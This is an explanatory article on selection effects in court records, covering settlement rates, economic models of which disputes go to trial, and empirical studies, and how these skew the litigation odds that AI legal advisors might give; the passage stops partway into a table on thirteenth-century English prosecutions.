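# Selection effects in court records and the odds given by AI legal advisors

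## How disputes end and what reaches the public record

Selection effects in court records are the differences between disputes that end in a decision anyone can read and the much larger number that do not. Many people with a legal grievance never sue. Many who do sue settle, meaning that the two sides agree to end the dispute without a court deciding who is right. Others drop the case or lose it on a procedural point. Lawyers have long judged new cases by the decided ones they know, and AI systems now do something similar for lawyers and for people without one. An AI legal advisor is any AI system that tells someone how strong a case is, or whether to sue, settle or go to trial. If decided cases differ from the rest, odds learned from them may be wrong for the person who asks. Sometimes the odds will still be right, and much of the subject is working out when.

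### From grievance to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker believes her employer has underpaid her overtime. She has a grievance, but no court has a record of it. Many grievances go no further. The Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States, found in 2017 that low-income households got inadequate or no legal help for 86% of their civil legal problems. If the worker asks her employer in writing for the money, the grievance becomes a claim. The employer may pay, refuse or offer half, and only the two of them will have a record of the exchange.

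The public record starts with the filing. According to *Civil Litigation*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts, a civil lawsuit formally begins when the plaintiff (the person suing) files a statement with the court. The court then keeps a docket, a running list of what the parties and the judge file in the case. The federal courts share one electronic system for these records, while states and counties run their own, with uneven public access.

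Next, either side may file a motion, which asks the judge for a ruling. The employer may ask the judge to dismiss the claim as legally hopeless, or later to grant summary judgment, a decision without trial for cases in which no important fact is in dispute. If the judge agrees and the case ends, it is an adjudicated case, meaning one that ends with a court's ruling, whether on a motion or after a trial. If the judge refuses, the record may contain a long reasoned opinion but no final result. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, point to earlier research showing that many cases settle shortly after such a refusal. A reader of the opinion then sees that the worker defeated the motion but not what she was paid.

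Settlements leave the least information in the public record. The docket may close with a one-line notice of dismissal. In American law the agreement is normally a private contract, and most settlements are confidential, according to Wikipedia's article *Settlement (litigation)*. American class actions, in which one suit covers many people with the same complaint, are an exception because a court has to approve the terms. English courts can use a Tomlin order, which halts a case on terms that the parties have put in a separate schedule. The order is part of the court's file, but the schedule, including the settlement sum, can stay confidential.

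Since 1957, New York has required lawyers who work for a contingent fee (a share of whatever the client recovers) to file a closing statement that gives the settlement amount, the fee and the expenses. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analyses these statements for 2004 to 2013. The statements are confidential, so an AI company collecting public legal text would not find them.

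A case goes to trial if it does not settle and is not ended by a motion. Even a trial may leave little to read, since juries usually return a verdict without reasons. Judges write opinions in only some cases, and only some of what they write reaches the law reports or the databases that lawyers search. The loser may appeal, which typically produces another opinion, often about whether the trial judge made a legal error rather than who was right on the facts. The decisions that lawyers cite most therefore come from disputes that at least one side kept pursuing.

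### Why the settlement rate is not one minus the trial rate

Trials are rare in the United States. In the official statistics, the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. Not all of the other cases settled. Alexander and colleagues trace the common claim that 95% of civil cases settle to studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of filings and counted the rest as settlements.

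That remainder also includes cases that judges dismissed or decided on summary judgment, default judgments against defendants who never answered, and suits that plaintiffs abandoned. If, in an invented example, two of 100 filed cases go to trial, judges end 25 by other rulings and plaintiffs abandon eight, then 65 have settled. *The Visible Trial*, an article in the University of Colorado's law review, likewise notes that trials are infrequent but that trial courts take an active part in resolving a majority of claims. According to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), George Priest and Benjamin Klein mistakenly took a trial rate of 1% to mean a settlement rate of 99%. Their 1984 model of which disputes go to trial is the starting point for most later work.

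Better counts of settlements start with the case files. In *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009) gathered data on about 3,300 federal cases from two districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. They showed that the settlement rate depends on the purpose of the count. A researcher who wants to count every lawsuit that ended without a final ruling would include a plaintiff who drops the case and gets nothing, but one who uses settlement as a sign that the plaintiff got something would not. Klerman and Lee, drawing on this study among others, put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds.

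Alexander and colleagues found a somewhat lower figure by another method. They used machine-learning models trained on 11 million docket entries to look for "party resolution", meaning any ending, of all or part of a case, that the parties reached themselves. They found one in about 57% of their federal cases. Almost 40,000 of these resolutions were missing from the main administrative database on federal litigation because of how court staff record outcomes. For each case, staff enter one of 22 codes for how it ended. One code is "settled", but the public codebook does not define it, and staff may instead record a deal as a voluntary dismissal or consent judgment. In an earlier study that Alexander and colleagues cite, Gillian Hadfield compared codes with docket sheets and found large numbers of settlements under "judgment on motion before trial" and under a residual category of dismissals.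 Because each case gets only one code, staff cannot record both outcomes when one defendant settles and another goes on to win.

Rates also differ by type of case. In the New York closing statements, 84% of cases settled and very few ended on a motion. Lawyers who earn nothing from a lost case have good reason to turn weak ones away, so these claims may be stronger than those courts usually see.

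Outside the United States, settlement rates are often 20% or lower, mainly in countries outside the common-law world, according to Klerman and Lee, who cite a 2022 survey of the largest economies by Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman. *Speedy Adjudication in Hard Cases and Low Settlement Rates in Easy Cases* (Chang 2019) compared Taiwanese courts with American federal courts. Even on a broad definition of settlement, fewer than 25% of the Taiwanese cases settled, against more than 70% of the American ones. Summary judgment barely existed in Taiwan but made up nearly a third of judgments on the merits in the American courts. A collection of Taiwanese judgments therefore probably covers a much larger share of the lawsuits filed than an American collection does. An AI advisor that learned from judgments in the same way in both places would miss a smaller share of lawsuits because of settlement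 in Taiwan, but in both places it would miss grievances that never became lawsuits.

### What a number drawn from the record means

A selection effect is a difference between the cases one can observe and all the cases one wants to know about, caused by how cases come to be observed. For example, if employers quietly pay every worker who kept time sheets, the overtime judgments will only be about workers who kept none.

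The plaintiff win rate is the share of cases in a given group that the plaintiff won, so it means little unless the group is named. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, drew a random sample of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. They coded 22% as plaintiff wins, 44% as plaintiff losses and 34% as settlements. The plaintiff win rate is thus 22% among filed cases and 33% among adjudicated ones. Counting every settlement as a win would raise the rate among filed cases to 56%.

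A reference class is the group of past cases whose results are used to estimate the odds in a new case. For the warehouse worker, it might be all wage claims in her state or only overtime claims against warehouses, and the two could give quite different odds.

An advisor's odds are calibrated if events it gives a probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time. If it gives each of 200 plaintiffs a 70% chance of winning and about 140 of them win, its odds are calibrated for those plaintiffs, but they may not be calibrated for anyone else.

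In a hypothetical set of 100 overtime lawsuits, 60 workers have time sheets and would each have an 80% chance of winning in court. The other 40 have none and would each have a 25% chance. Employers settle the 60 strong cases and fight the rest. The public record then holds 40 judgments, ten of them for the worker, a plaintiff win rate of 25%. If a court had decided all 100 cases, workers would have won 58. An advisor that always answers "25%" is perfectly calibrated on the judgments, but its estimate is 55 percentage points too low for a worker with time sheets. Adding more such judgments would not help, because none of them involves a worker with time sheets. If employers instead settled the weak claims to save legal fees and fought the strong ones, the record would overstate workers' overall chances.

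### How AI advisors meet the record

Court records reach AI advisors by roughly three routes, and a system may use more than one.

Training text is the least visible source. The language model behind a chatbot learns from a huge amount of writing, which can include court opinions, news reports, textbooks and law firms' websites. When someone asks about their chances, the model can answer from patterns in that text without looking anything up. The text is a skewed sample because opinions come from adjudicated cases, newspapers favour striking verdicts, and law firms advertise their successes. It also includes secondhand statistics. Alexander and colleagues found that the websites of a large law firm and an online law dictionary, the sort of pages a model might learn from, claimed that about 95% of cases settle. A chatbot that repeats the figure would be passing on an old counting mistake,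 which is a different problem from having learned from too few settled cases.

When a user asks a question, a retrieval system searches a database of decisions for those closest to the user's description and gives them to the language model, which bases its answer on them. This makes the sources easier to check, but the search cannot find disputes that settled without an opinion. It returns the closest decisions in the database even if most similar disputes ended in a confidential payment. A handful of retrieved opinions is also a poor basis for estimating the odds, because the search selects them for similarity to the user's dispute, not as a representative sample of outcomes.

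The remaining route is a statistical model fitted to coded outcomes. Researchers or companies record some facts about many past cases and how each one ended, then fit a model that turns the facts of a new case into a probability. Lera and colleagues built a system that, for each filing in a case, finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had already ended and records how often plaintiffs prevailed in them. The model combines this with information about the court, the parties, the judge and the law firms, and gives separate probabilities for a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. Lera and colleagues point out that most earlier work used only adjudicated cases and predicted only which side won.

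Including settlement as an outcome removes one source of selection, but the coding can introduce another. Lera and colleagues count a case as settled only if the record identifies it as a settlement, and they count a dismissal that ends the case as a plaintiff loss. A worker who took a confidential payment and then withdrew her suit could therefore appear in the data as having lost. This may partly explain why their settlement share is 34% when other American estimates are near two-thirds, though their mix of courts and case types also differs. The three-way coding also omits the settlement amount, so settlements of $500 and $500,000 are coded the same way.

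Selection in court records does not prove that any particular AI advisor gives bad odds. Showing that it makes a system's odds wrong requires separate evidence, because the system might correct for the missing cases, or its odds might be wrong for an unrelated reason, such as misreading a statute. The practical question is when a selected record leads to wrong advice about suing, settling or going to trial.

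The answer can differ for each of those decisions, even with the same record. Suppose each of the 100 overtime lawsuits is worth $10,000, ignoring legal costs. A worker with time sheets who hears that plaintiffs win 25% of the time may decide not to sue, although everyone in her position who sued got a settlement. If she does sue and the employer offers $4,000, the offer looks generous because the 25% rate implies she can expect only $2,500 in court, when she can actually expect $8,000. But 25% is the right number for a worker without time sheets who is deciding whether to go on to judgment after her employer has refused to settle, because her case is like the 40 that courts decided.

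## Models of which disputes settle and which are tried

The overtime example was based on the assumption that employers settle strong claims and fight weak ones. Since the early 1970s, economists have tried to derive such patterns from the choices of two sides who each compare a settlement with what they expect from a trial. Their models matter to anyone who estimates odds from court records, because each implies a different relation between decided cases and settled ones. Most of these economists simplify by ignoring motions, so every dispute in their models either settles or goes to trial.

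### Why two sides fail to settle

Suppose a plaintiff will receive $100,000 if she wins at trial, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, she expects $60,000 from the judgment minus $10,000 in costs, so she will accept any settlement above $50,000. If the defendant also thinks her chance is 60%, he expects to lose $60,000 plus his own $10,000 in costs, so he will pay anything below $70,000. Any settlement between $50,000 and $70,000 leaves both sides better off than they expect to be after a trial. Two sides who agree about the odds therefore have a reason to settle, whether the claim is strong or weak.

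If the defendant instead puts her chance at 30%, he will pay no more than 40. She wants at least 50, and the case goes to trial. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out the general condition in the early 1970s. A case goes to trial if

$$P_pJ - C_p + S_p > P_dJ + C_d - S_d$$

Here $J$ is the damages the court would award, $P_p$ is the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that she will win, and $P_d$ is the defendant's estimate of that same probability. $C_p$ and $C_d$ are the two sides' costs of a trial, and $S_p$ and $S_d$ their costs of settling. The left side is the smallest sum the plaintiff would accept, and the right side is the largest sum the defendant would pay. Writing $C$ for the total cost of a trial and $S$ for the total cost of a settlement, the condition becomes

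$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

In the example, the right side is 20/100, so the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's.

The two sides obviously cannot settle if no sum is acceptable to both. Priest and Klein also assumed that they always settle when such a sum exists. Klerman and Lee point out that this is much less obvious, since the sides can fail to agree while each holds out for a larger share of the gain from settling.

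### Priest and Klein's model

The condition does not specify where the two estimates come from. Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) derives them from the facts of the dispute. It represents each case by a point $y$ on a line, where $y$ measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The plaintiff wins if $y$ lies above the decision standard, a point $y^*$ on the same line.

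*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates the idea with a traffic accident. The speed limit is 30 miles per hour, so $y^*$ is 30, and $y$ is the driver's true speed. Neither side knows $y$ exactly. The driver remembers a glance at the speedometer, the injured person saw the car coming, and both have heard the witnesses. In Priest and Klein's notation, the plaintiff's estimate is $y_p = y + \epsilon_p$ and the defendant's is $y_d = y + \epsilon_d$. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. Their standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures their typical size.

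Both sides know the speed limit, and both know that their own estimates may be off. Each therefore turns an estimate of the speed into a probability:

$$P_p = \Phi\left(\frac{y_p - y^*}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P_d = \Phi\left(\frac{y_d - y^*}{\sigma}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre.

Let $\sigma$ be 5 miles per hour. If the plaintiff's estimate is 30, she gives herself a 50% chance. If the defendant's estimate is 25, one standard deviation lower, he gives her 16%, so they disagree by 34 percentage points. Now suppose the plaintiff's estimate is 20 and the defendant's is 15. They are still 5 miles per hour apart, but she puts her chance at about 2% and he puts it at 0.1%, a disagreement of only about 2 points. With the costs in the earlier example, the 34-point disagreement leads to a trial and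 the 2-point one to a small settlement. Disputes far above the limit also settle. If the car was doing 50, even errors of 5 miles per hour in opposite directions leave both sides nearly certain that the driver is liable, and they settle for a large sum. Disputes near the standard are therefore the most likely to go to trial.

This result depends on measuring cases by their facts, whereas most later models use the plaintiff's probability of winning. Klerman and Lee suggest that the reason for using facts is that a scale of facts has no endpoints, so errors can be the same size everywhere. If the plaintiff's probability of winning were near 0% or 100%, an error of fixed size would sometimes produce an estimate outside that range.

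Priest and Klein's famous 50% follows from the concentration of trials around the standard. Let $\Pi(y)$ be the probability that a dispute at point $y$ goes to trial and $g(y)$ the frequency of disputes at that point. The plaintiff win rate among tried cases is then

$$W = \frac{\int_{y^*}^{\infty}\Pi(y)\,g(y)\,dy}{\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Pi(y)\,g(y)\,dy}$$

The numerator counts the tried cases above the standard, and the denominator counts all tried cases. When the two sides have the same amount at stake, $\Pi$ has the same shape on both sides of $y^*$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $\Pi$ becomes a narrow spike at $y^*$. $g$ hardly changes across such a narrow band, so it cancels out of the fraction and leaves one half. In the traffic example, very accurate parties would go to trial only over drivers who were doing just under or just over 30, in about equal numbers. The 50% describes this mix of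 cases, and in the model the facts of each case determine who wins it.

Priest and Klein supported the argument with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman (2016) supplied the proof 32 years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, showing that the limit of 50% holds for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and nowhere zero. The errors don't have to be bell-shaped either.

In Priest and Klein's original formulas, the parties ignore background knowledge about how fast people usually drive. A plaintiff whose estimate is exactly 30 gives herself a 50% chance, even if very few drivers ever exceed 30 and she ought to suspect that her estimate is too high. Lee and Klerman also proved that the limit is 50% whether or not the parties use this knowledge.

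A more basic objection is that the two sides in the model never talk. If they compared their evidence honestly, they might come to agree and settle. Lee and Klerman reply that this depends on why the sides disagree. If each side has seen different evidence, sharing it would narrow the gap, though neither may want to share honestly. But they may have seen the same evidence and disagree about what a court will make of it, in which case talking may not help. In this explanation of trials, which economists call divergent expectations, each side makes its own error in estimating the case, and the two fail to settle when their estimates are far apart.

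### Five hypotheses

Klerman and Lee identify five claims in Priest and Klein's article, and some have held up much better than others. People often remember the article only for the 50% figure.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Standing in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried disputes are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. | True in Priest and Klein's model and in nearly all others |
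| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, the plaintiff win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' predictions become perfectly accurate. | True in Priest and Klein's model |
| Fifty-percent bias | With equal stakes, the plaintiff win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | True for very accurate parties; otherwise true only for some distributions of disputes |
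| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the tried cases. | True in Priest and Klein's model as predictions become very accurate |
| No inferences | The plaintiff win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the courts. | False under a range of plausible assumptions |

The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is the one that would give analysts a rule of thumb for correcting court records. If selection always pulled the win rate towards 50%, an analyst who saw plaintiffs winning 30% of trials would know that they would have won an even smaller share of the disputes that settled. Lee and Klerman could prove the hypothesis for less accurate parties only by assuming that the distribution of disputes is symmetric and "logarithmically concave", a technical condition that the bell curve meets but distributions with heavier tails do not. Neither assumption is enough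 on its own, and an analyst who sees only the tried cases cannot check whether the full distribution meets both.

Stakes are unequal when a judgment has consequences beyond the case. A manufacturer that loses a product-liability trial may face more suits and a damaged reputation, while a patent owner who loses may be unable to enforce the patent against anyone else. If the plaintiff gains $\alpha J$ from a victory that costs the defendant $J$, the condition for trial becomes $\alpha P_p - P_d > (C-S)/J$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the defendant has more to lose, so he will pay more to settle claims he might well lose, and the cases left for trial tend to favour him. If $\alpha$ is 1.5 and $(C-S)/J$ is 0.2, even a case that both sides know the plaintiff will win goes to trial, because 1.5 − 1 is more than 0.2. The plaintiff gains so much from the judgment that the defendant will not offer enough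 to settle. With stakes this unequal, the plaintiff win rate approaches 100% as predictions become accurate.

### How far real courts are from the limit

If both sides predicted every case perfectly, no case would go to trial and there would be no win rate to observe. The win rate approaches 50% as trials disappear. How well 50% approximates the win rate in real courts depends on how rare trials are and how fast the rate approaches that limit.

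Under Priest and Klein's assumptions, selection moves the plaintiff win rate towards 50%, but the rate gets close only when almost every dispute settles. Suppose that disputes follow a bell curve, that $(C-S)/J$ is one third, the value they used, and that the standard is placed so that plaintiffs would win 16% of disputes if all of them went to trial. If the parties' errors are as widely spread as the disputes, about 13% of disputes go to trial and plaintiffs win about 23% of those. Halving the errors reduces trials to about 7% of disputes and raises the win rate to about 31%. With errors a tenth of their original size, only about 1.5% of disputes go to trial, and plaintiffs win about 46% of them.

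Priest and Klein greatly overestimated the settlement rate, so they thought that American courts were in that position. Klerman and Lee therefore conclude that the results about the limit are probably irrelevant in practice. They also fault Priest and Klein's value of one third for $(C-S)/J$, which Priest and Klein took from the usual contingent fee. A client who owes a third of the proceeds whether or not the case settles saves nothing on that fee by settling, and the figure leaves out the defendant's costs.

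Even if Priest and Klein were right about why cases go to trial, the plaintiff win rate could be almost anything in a country where courts decide most lawsuits. A 50% win rate is therefore a poor default for an AI legal advisor.

### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, both sides make errors of the same typical size, but in real disputes one side often knows more. An employer may know from its own records whether an overtime claim is sound, and a surgeon may know that her hand slipped. Economists call this asymmetric information. *Settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2012), a survey of bargaining models, describes how it became a central theme of the field. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) showed how it can make settlement fail, using a model in which the side that knows less makes a single offer and the side that knows more accepts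 or refuses it.

A small example shows how this affects which cases settle and which are tried. Half of all claims are strong, with an 80% chance of winning at trial, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. Damages are again 100, and a trial costs each side 10. The defendant knows whether the claim is strong, but the plaintiff knows only that half of all claims are strong. She makes one demand, which he can accept or reject.

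If she demands 90, a defendant facing a strong claim pays, because a trial would cost him 80 in expected damages plus 10 in costs. A defendant facing a weak claim expects a trial to cost only 30, so he refuses. She then goes to trial and expects to net 10, which is 20 in damages less 10 in costs. On average she gets (90 + 10)/2 = 50. If she demanded 30, every defendant would pay, but she would get only 30. If she demanded more than 90, every defendant would refuse and she would net 40 on average. She therefore demands 90. The strong claims settle and the weak ones go to trial, where plaintiffs win 20% of the time.

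In the next version of the example, only the plaintiff knows whether her claim is strong, and the defendant makes one offer. A plaintiff with a weak claim expects to net 10 from a trial, and one with a strong claim expects to net 70. If the defendant offers 10, the weak claims settle and the strong ones go to trial at a cost to him of 90 each, so his average cost across all claims is 50. Offering 70 would settle every claim at a cost of 70 each, and offering nothing would send every claim to trial at an average cost of 60. He therefore offers 10, and plaintiffs win 80% of the cases tried.

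Both versions have the same claims, law and costs, and plaintiffs in both would win 50% of cases if every case went to trial. Selection moves the win rate to 20% in one version and 80% in the other. Someone who used the fifty-percent bias hypothesis to correct either record would adjust it in the wrong direction.

As in the overtime example, the 20% figure applies only to a plaintiff whose demand the defendant has already refused. Before she makes a demand, suing and demanding 90 is worth 50 to her on average, whereas an estimate based on the tried cases would be 20 − 10 = 10.

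The sorting depends on the numbers. If fewer than a quarter of the claims were strong, the plaintiff would do better to demand 30, and no case would go to trial. If a trial cost her more than 20, she would lose money by trying a weak claim. The defendant would know this and would not believe her threat to go to court in those cases.

Bebchuk's own model has a continuous range of claims instead of two kinds. When the defendant has the information, every claim above some cutoff in strength settles and every weaker claim goes to trial, including those the defendant is almost sure to win. In Priest and Klein's model such hopeless claims nearly always settle. The public record therefore contains close cases in Priest and Klein's model, but cases that favour the better-informed side in Bebchuk's.

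In a related family, called signalling models, the informed side makes the offer and the other side tries to infer from it how strong the claim is. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde developed the best-known version in 1986. In a later adaptation, the defendant is the informed side. A plaintiff who accepted every low offer would encourage defendants with bad cases to make them, so she refuses low offers more often than high ones. A claim with probability $q$ of winning goes to trial with probability $1 - e^{-(1-q)/K}$, where $K$ is the two sides' total trial costs divided by the damages. With $K$ at 0.2, a claim with an 80% chance of winning goes to trial 63% of the time and one with a 20% chance 98% of the time. These trial rates are far above any in American courts, but weaker claims go to trial more often, as in Bebchuk's model.

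*An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton, 2000) extends the analysis back to before the accident. In the model, potential defendants first decide whether to take proper care, and only they know what they did. Careless defendants settle more often, so careful ones make up a disproportionate share of those who go to trial. If courts are equally likely to err in either direction, plaintiffs generally win fewer than half of tried cases. Hylton found an exception when the stakes are low and most defendants were careless.

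His model also implies that the plaintiff win rate at trial can fall when courts start to hold careful defendants liable by mistake more often. Careless defendants may respond by settling more, which leaves a larger share of careful defendants at trial. An AI system trained on the resulting judgments would then be learning from data in which plaintiffs win less often, even though the courts had become more favourable to them.

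Private information can concern the amount of harm as well as liability. If only the plaintiff knows how badly she was hurt, less serious cases tend to settle and more serious ones tend to reach court, a general pattern that Daughety and Reinganum draw from the bargaining literature. A record of judgments would then overstate the value of a typical claim, even if its win rate were accurate.

In most real disputes each side knows something the other doesn't. Klerman, Lee and Liu give the example of a dismissed employee who sues for discrimination. She may know more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer may know more about how her work compared with her colleagues'. Each can also find out part of what the other knows. In most versions of their model of this overlapping information, close cases were again the most likely to go to trial. But the win rate could still be far from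 50%, because it favoured whichever side made the final offer. A plaintiff who makes the last demand can set it so that she settles nearly all the cases she is likely to lose and tries the ones in which she has a modest advantage. Such plaintiffs could therefore win a large majority of trials even though the evidence in each one only slightly favoured them.

### Any win rate is possible

The 20% and 80% in the example are arbitrary, and Shavell (1996) generalized this in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*. In a simple and widely used model with asymmetric information, the plaintiff win rate at trial can take any value, and the rate at which plaintiffs would have won the settled cases can be any other value. Shavell concluded that 50% is not a central tendency in theory or in fact.

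When the defendant has the information, only the weaker claims go to trial, so the win rate at trial equals those claims' chance of winning. If the weak claims in the example instead have a 65% chance and the strong ones 90%, the plaintiff does best to demand 100. The strong claims then settle, and plaintiffs win 65% of the trials. They would have won 77.5% if every case had gone to trial, so this time selection has moved the win rate towards 50%. The defendant still has the information and the plaintiff still makes the demand, as in the version where selection moved the win rate from 50% to 20%.

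Shavell thought that the tendency towards 50% in Priest and Klein's model came from giving both sides similar and accurate information. Gelbach's working paper *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2013, revised 2016) showed that those features are not enough to produce that tendency. Gelbach reduced each model to three parts, which he calls its reduced form: how often each pair of beliefs about the plaintiff's chances occurs, how likely a case is to go to trial given those beliefs, and how often the plaintiff would win given those beliefs.

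Gelbach proved that a generalised Priest-Klein model, in which stakes and costs vary from case to case, can reproduce the reduced form of any of the rival models. Economists had often dismissed the Priest-Klein trial condition because it does not describe how the parties bargain. Gelbach answers that data on trials can seldom rule it out, and that the alternatives also describe bargaining unrealistically. In Bebchuk's model, for instance, a defendant who receives a demand cannot make a counteroffer.

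Gelbach then constructed a case in which both sides are almost always right, yet the plaintiffs' win rate at trial can be anything. The numbers here are invented to illustrate it. In 60% of disputes both sides correctly expect the plaintiff to win, and in 30% both correctly expect her to lose. In 5% the plaintiff puts her chance at 80% and the defendant puts it at 20%. In the last 5% these beliefs are reversed. Only the disputes in which each side is optimistic about its own chances go to trial. If plaintiffs are right whenever the two sides disagree, they win 80% of trials. If defendants are right, plaintiffs win 20%. In both versions, plaintiffs would have won 65% of the time if every dispute had gone to trial.

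If each group of disagreements shrinks from 5% to 0.5% of disputes, the parties are right more often, but the win rate at trial does not change. This is consistent with Lee and Klerman's proof. In Priest and Klein's model, better prediction means smaller errors, which confine trials to disputes just above or below the standard. In Gelbach's example, errors become rarer but stay the same size, so the remaining trials are not pushed towards an even balance. Better forecasts, including those from AI systems, therefore need not push trial win rates towards 50%.

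### What a change in the win rate can reveal

Priest and Klein came close to saying that win rates are useless as evidence about the law, since in their view plaintiffs would win about the same share of trials whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argued instead that selection is only partial, so it reduces the effect of a legal change on the win rate without removing it. A rise in the win rate can then show that the law has moved in plaintiffs' favour, even if its level is weak evidence about the disputes that settled.

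Suppose, in the earlier calculation with Priest and Klein's assumptions, that the legal standard moves so that plaintiffs would win 50% of all disputes instead of 16%. With the middle-sized errors, the win rate at trial rises from about 31% to 50%, a smaller change but still easy to see. With the smallest errors, it rises only from about 46% to 50%, which a researcher with a few hundred cases might miss. Klerman and Lee expected the effect of a change in the legal standard to be detectable in samples of reasonable size under a wide range of plausible assumptions. They found that changes in damages have no such predictable effect on the win rate.

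Gelbach called this optimism unwarranted. Klerman and Lee's proof for Priest and Klein's model requires the distribution of disputes to be logarithmically concave. Gelbach plotted a normal distribution, which meets the condition, beside a Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which does not. The two curves look almost identical. Since nobody can observe the "quality" of every dispute, he saw no way to know which kind of curve applies.

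He also showed how a change in plaintiffs' favour can lower the win rate when the defendant has the information. In an example with damages still at 100 and costs at 10 each, a third of claims have a 20% chance of winning, a third 50% and a third 80%. The plaintiff does best to demand 90, which settles only the strongest claims. The others go to trial, and plaintiffs win 35% of them. Then a new law raises most of the 20% claims to 50%, so that one-twelfth of claims have a 20% chance, seven-twelfths 50% and a third still 80%. With so many claims at 50%, the plaintiff now does better to demand 60, which settles those claims too. Only the weakest claims reach trial, so the win rate falls from 35% to 20%, even though the share of claims that plaintiffs would win if all were tried has risen from 50% to 57.5%.

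Klerman and Lee had acknowledged this possibility, and their result for such models applies to a legal change that is "sufficiently" favourable to plaintiffs. The disagreement is about how often real changes are favourable enough. Their argument refutes the claim that win rates can never reveal anything about the law. But Gelbach's example shows that a system tracking judgments over time should not treat a falling plaintiff win rate as proof that the law has turned against plaintiffs. It would need evidence about what happened to settlements in the same period.

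### Why there is no general correction

A developer who knows that most similar disputes settled still cannot tell from the win rate at trial whether to raise or lower an AI advisor's odds for people who have not yet sued. If the advisor learned from judgments in which plaintiffs won a little over 20% of the time, either adjustment could be right. In the calculation based on Priest and Klein's assumptions, a 23% win rate at trial came from a pool of disputes in which plaintiffs would have won 16%, so the odds should go down. In the example with an informed defendant, a 20% win rate came from a pool in which plaintiffs would have won 50%, so the odds should go up substantially.

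The right adjustment for selection might even be zero. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) presents a model in which settled and tried cases do not differ. That model fits the confidential New York closing statements, but so do generalised versions of the screening, signalling and Priest-Klein models. Even data that include settlement amounts may therefore not show which process selected the cases.

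Knowing how often cases go to trial helps somewhat. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), Siegelman and Waldfogel estimated trial rates and win rates together, because Priest and Klein's model predicts both from the decision standard, the size of the parties' errors and the inequality of their stakes. But the accuracy of such an estimate depends on whether the parties behave as Priest and Klein described. To correct the odds for a particular kind of dispute, a developer needs to know who held the important information, who made the final offer and what each side stood to lose, or needs direct evidence of how strong the settled cases were.

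## Studies that compare settled and tried disputes

Direct evidence of how strong settled cases were is hard to get, but a few researchers have found some in doctors' opinions of insurance claims, medieval verdicts on settled cases and confidential settlement amounts. Most others have had to work from decided cases, which provide much less information about settled ones.

### Doctors' reviews of malpractice claims

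Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, examined 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five insurers. Insurers close a file once the claim has been settled, tried or dropped, so the files include many disputes that left no court decision. Doctors read the files and judged whether a medical error had injured the patient. Of the claims that involved error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman and Lee consider this perhaps the best test of whether tried disputes differ from the rest.

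A gap of that size considerably changes the mix of cases that reach trial. If 60 of every 100 claims involve error, six of those 60 go to trial, along with about nine of the other 40, so error claims make up 60% of all claims but only about 40% of trials. Whatever the starting mix, the odds that a claim involves error are less than half as high (10/23) among tried claims as among all claims. An AI advisor that learned only from malpractice verdicts would tend to underestimate the chances of a patient who has just made a claim, even if juries never made mistakes.

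Juries do make mistakes, and the doctors were judging medical error rather than predicting verdicts. Studdert and Mello also found that when reviewers thought it was a close call whether an error had occurred, patients with apparently good claims were more likely to get nothing, and patients with apparently bad ones were more likely to get paid. The 10% and 23% figures compare tried claims with all untried claims, including those that patients dropped, so they do not show how strong the settled claims were on their own.

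Klerman and Lee suggest two reasons why defendants might settle the claims they deserve to lose. A doctor's reputation is at stake as well as the money, and a doctor usually knows more than the patient about what went wrong. These data cannot separate the two explanations. The first corresponds to unequal stakes in Priest and Klein's model, and the second to private information in Bebchuk's.

### Verdicts on settled cases in medieval England

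In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime or their relatives often brought prosecutions themselves, and they could settle with the accused for money. From 1239, royal judges usually sent the accused to a jury even if the prosecutor had given up the case. The jurors were local men whom the judges expected to know the facts before coming to court, so they could give a verdict without the prosecutor's help.

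In one case from Bedfordshire in 1247, a man named John accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him. By the time the royal judges arrived, John no longer wanted to prosecute, and the jurors reported that the two sides had settled. They then described how Ivo had struck John on the head with a hatchet, taken him by boat to another county and framed him for theft. Despite the settlement, Ivo had to promise the king 40 marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

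In *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (2012), Klerman analysed 240 such prosecutions from 1239 to 1263. For each, the court rolls show both the verdict and whether the prosecutor had settled, dropped the case or pursued it to trial. "Partly guilty" in the table means the jury convicted the accused of a lesser offence or of only some of the charges.

| What the prosecutor did | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
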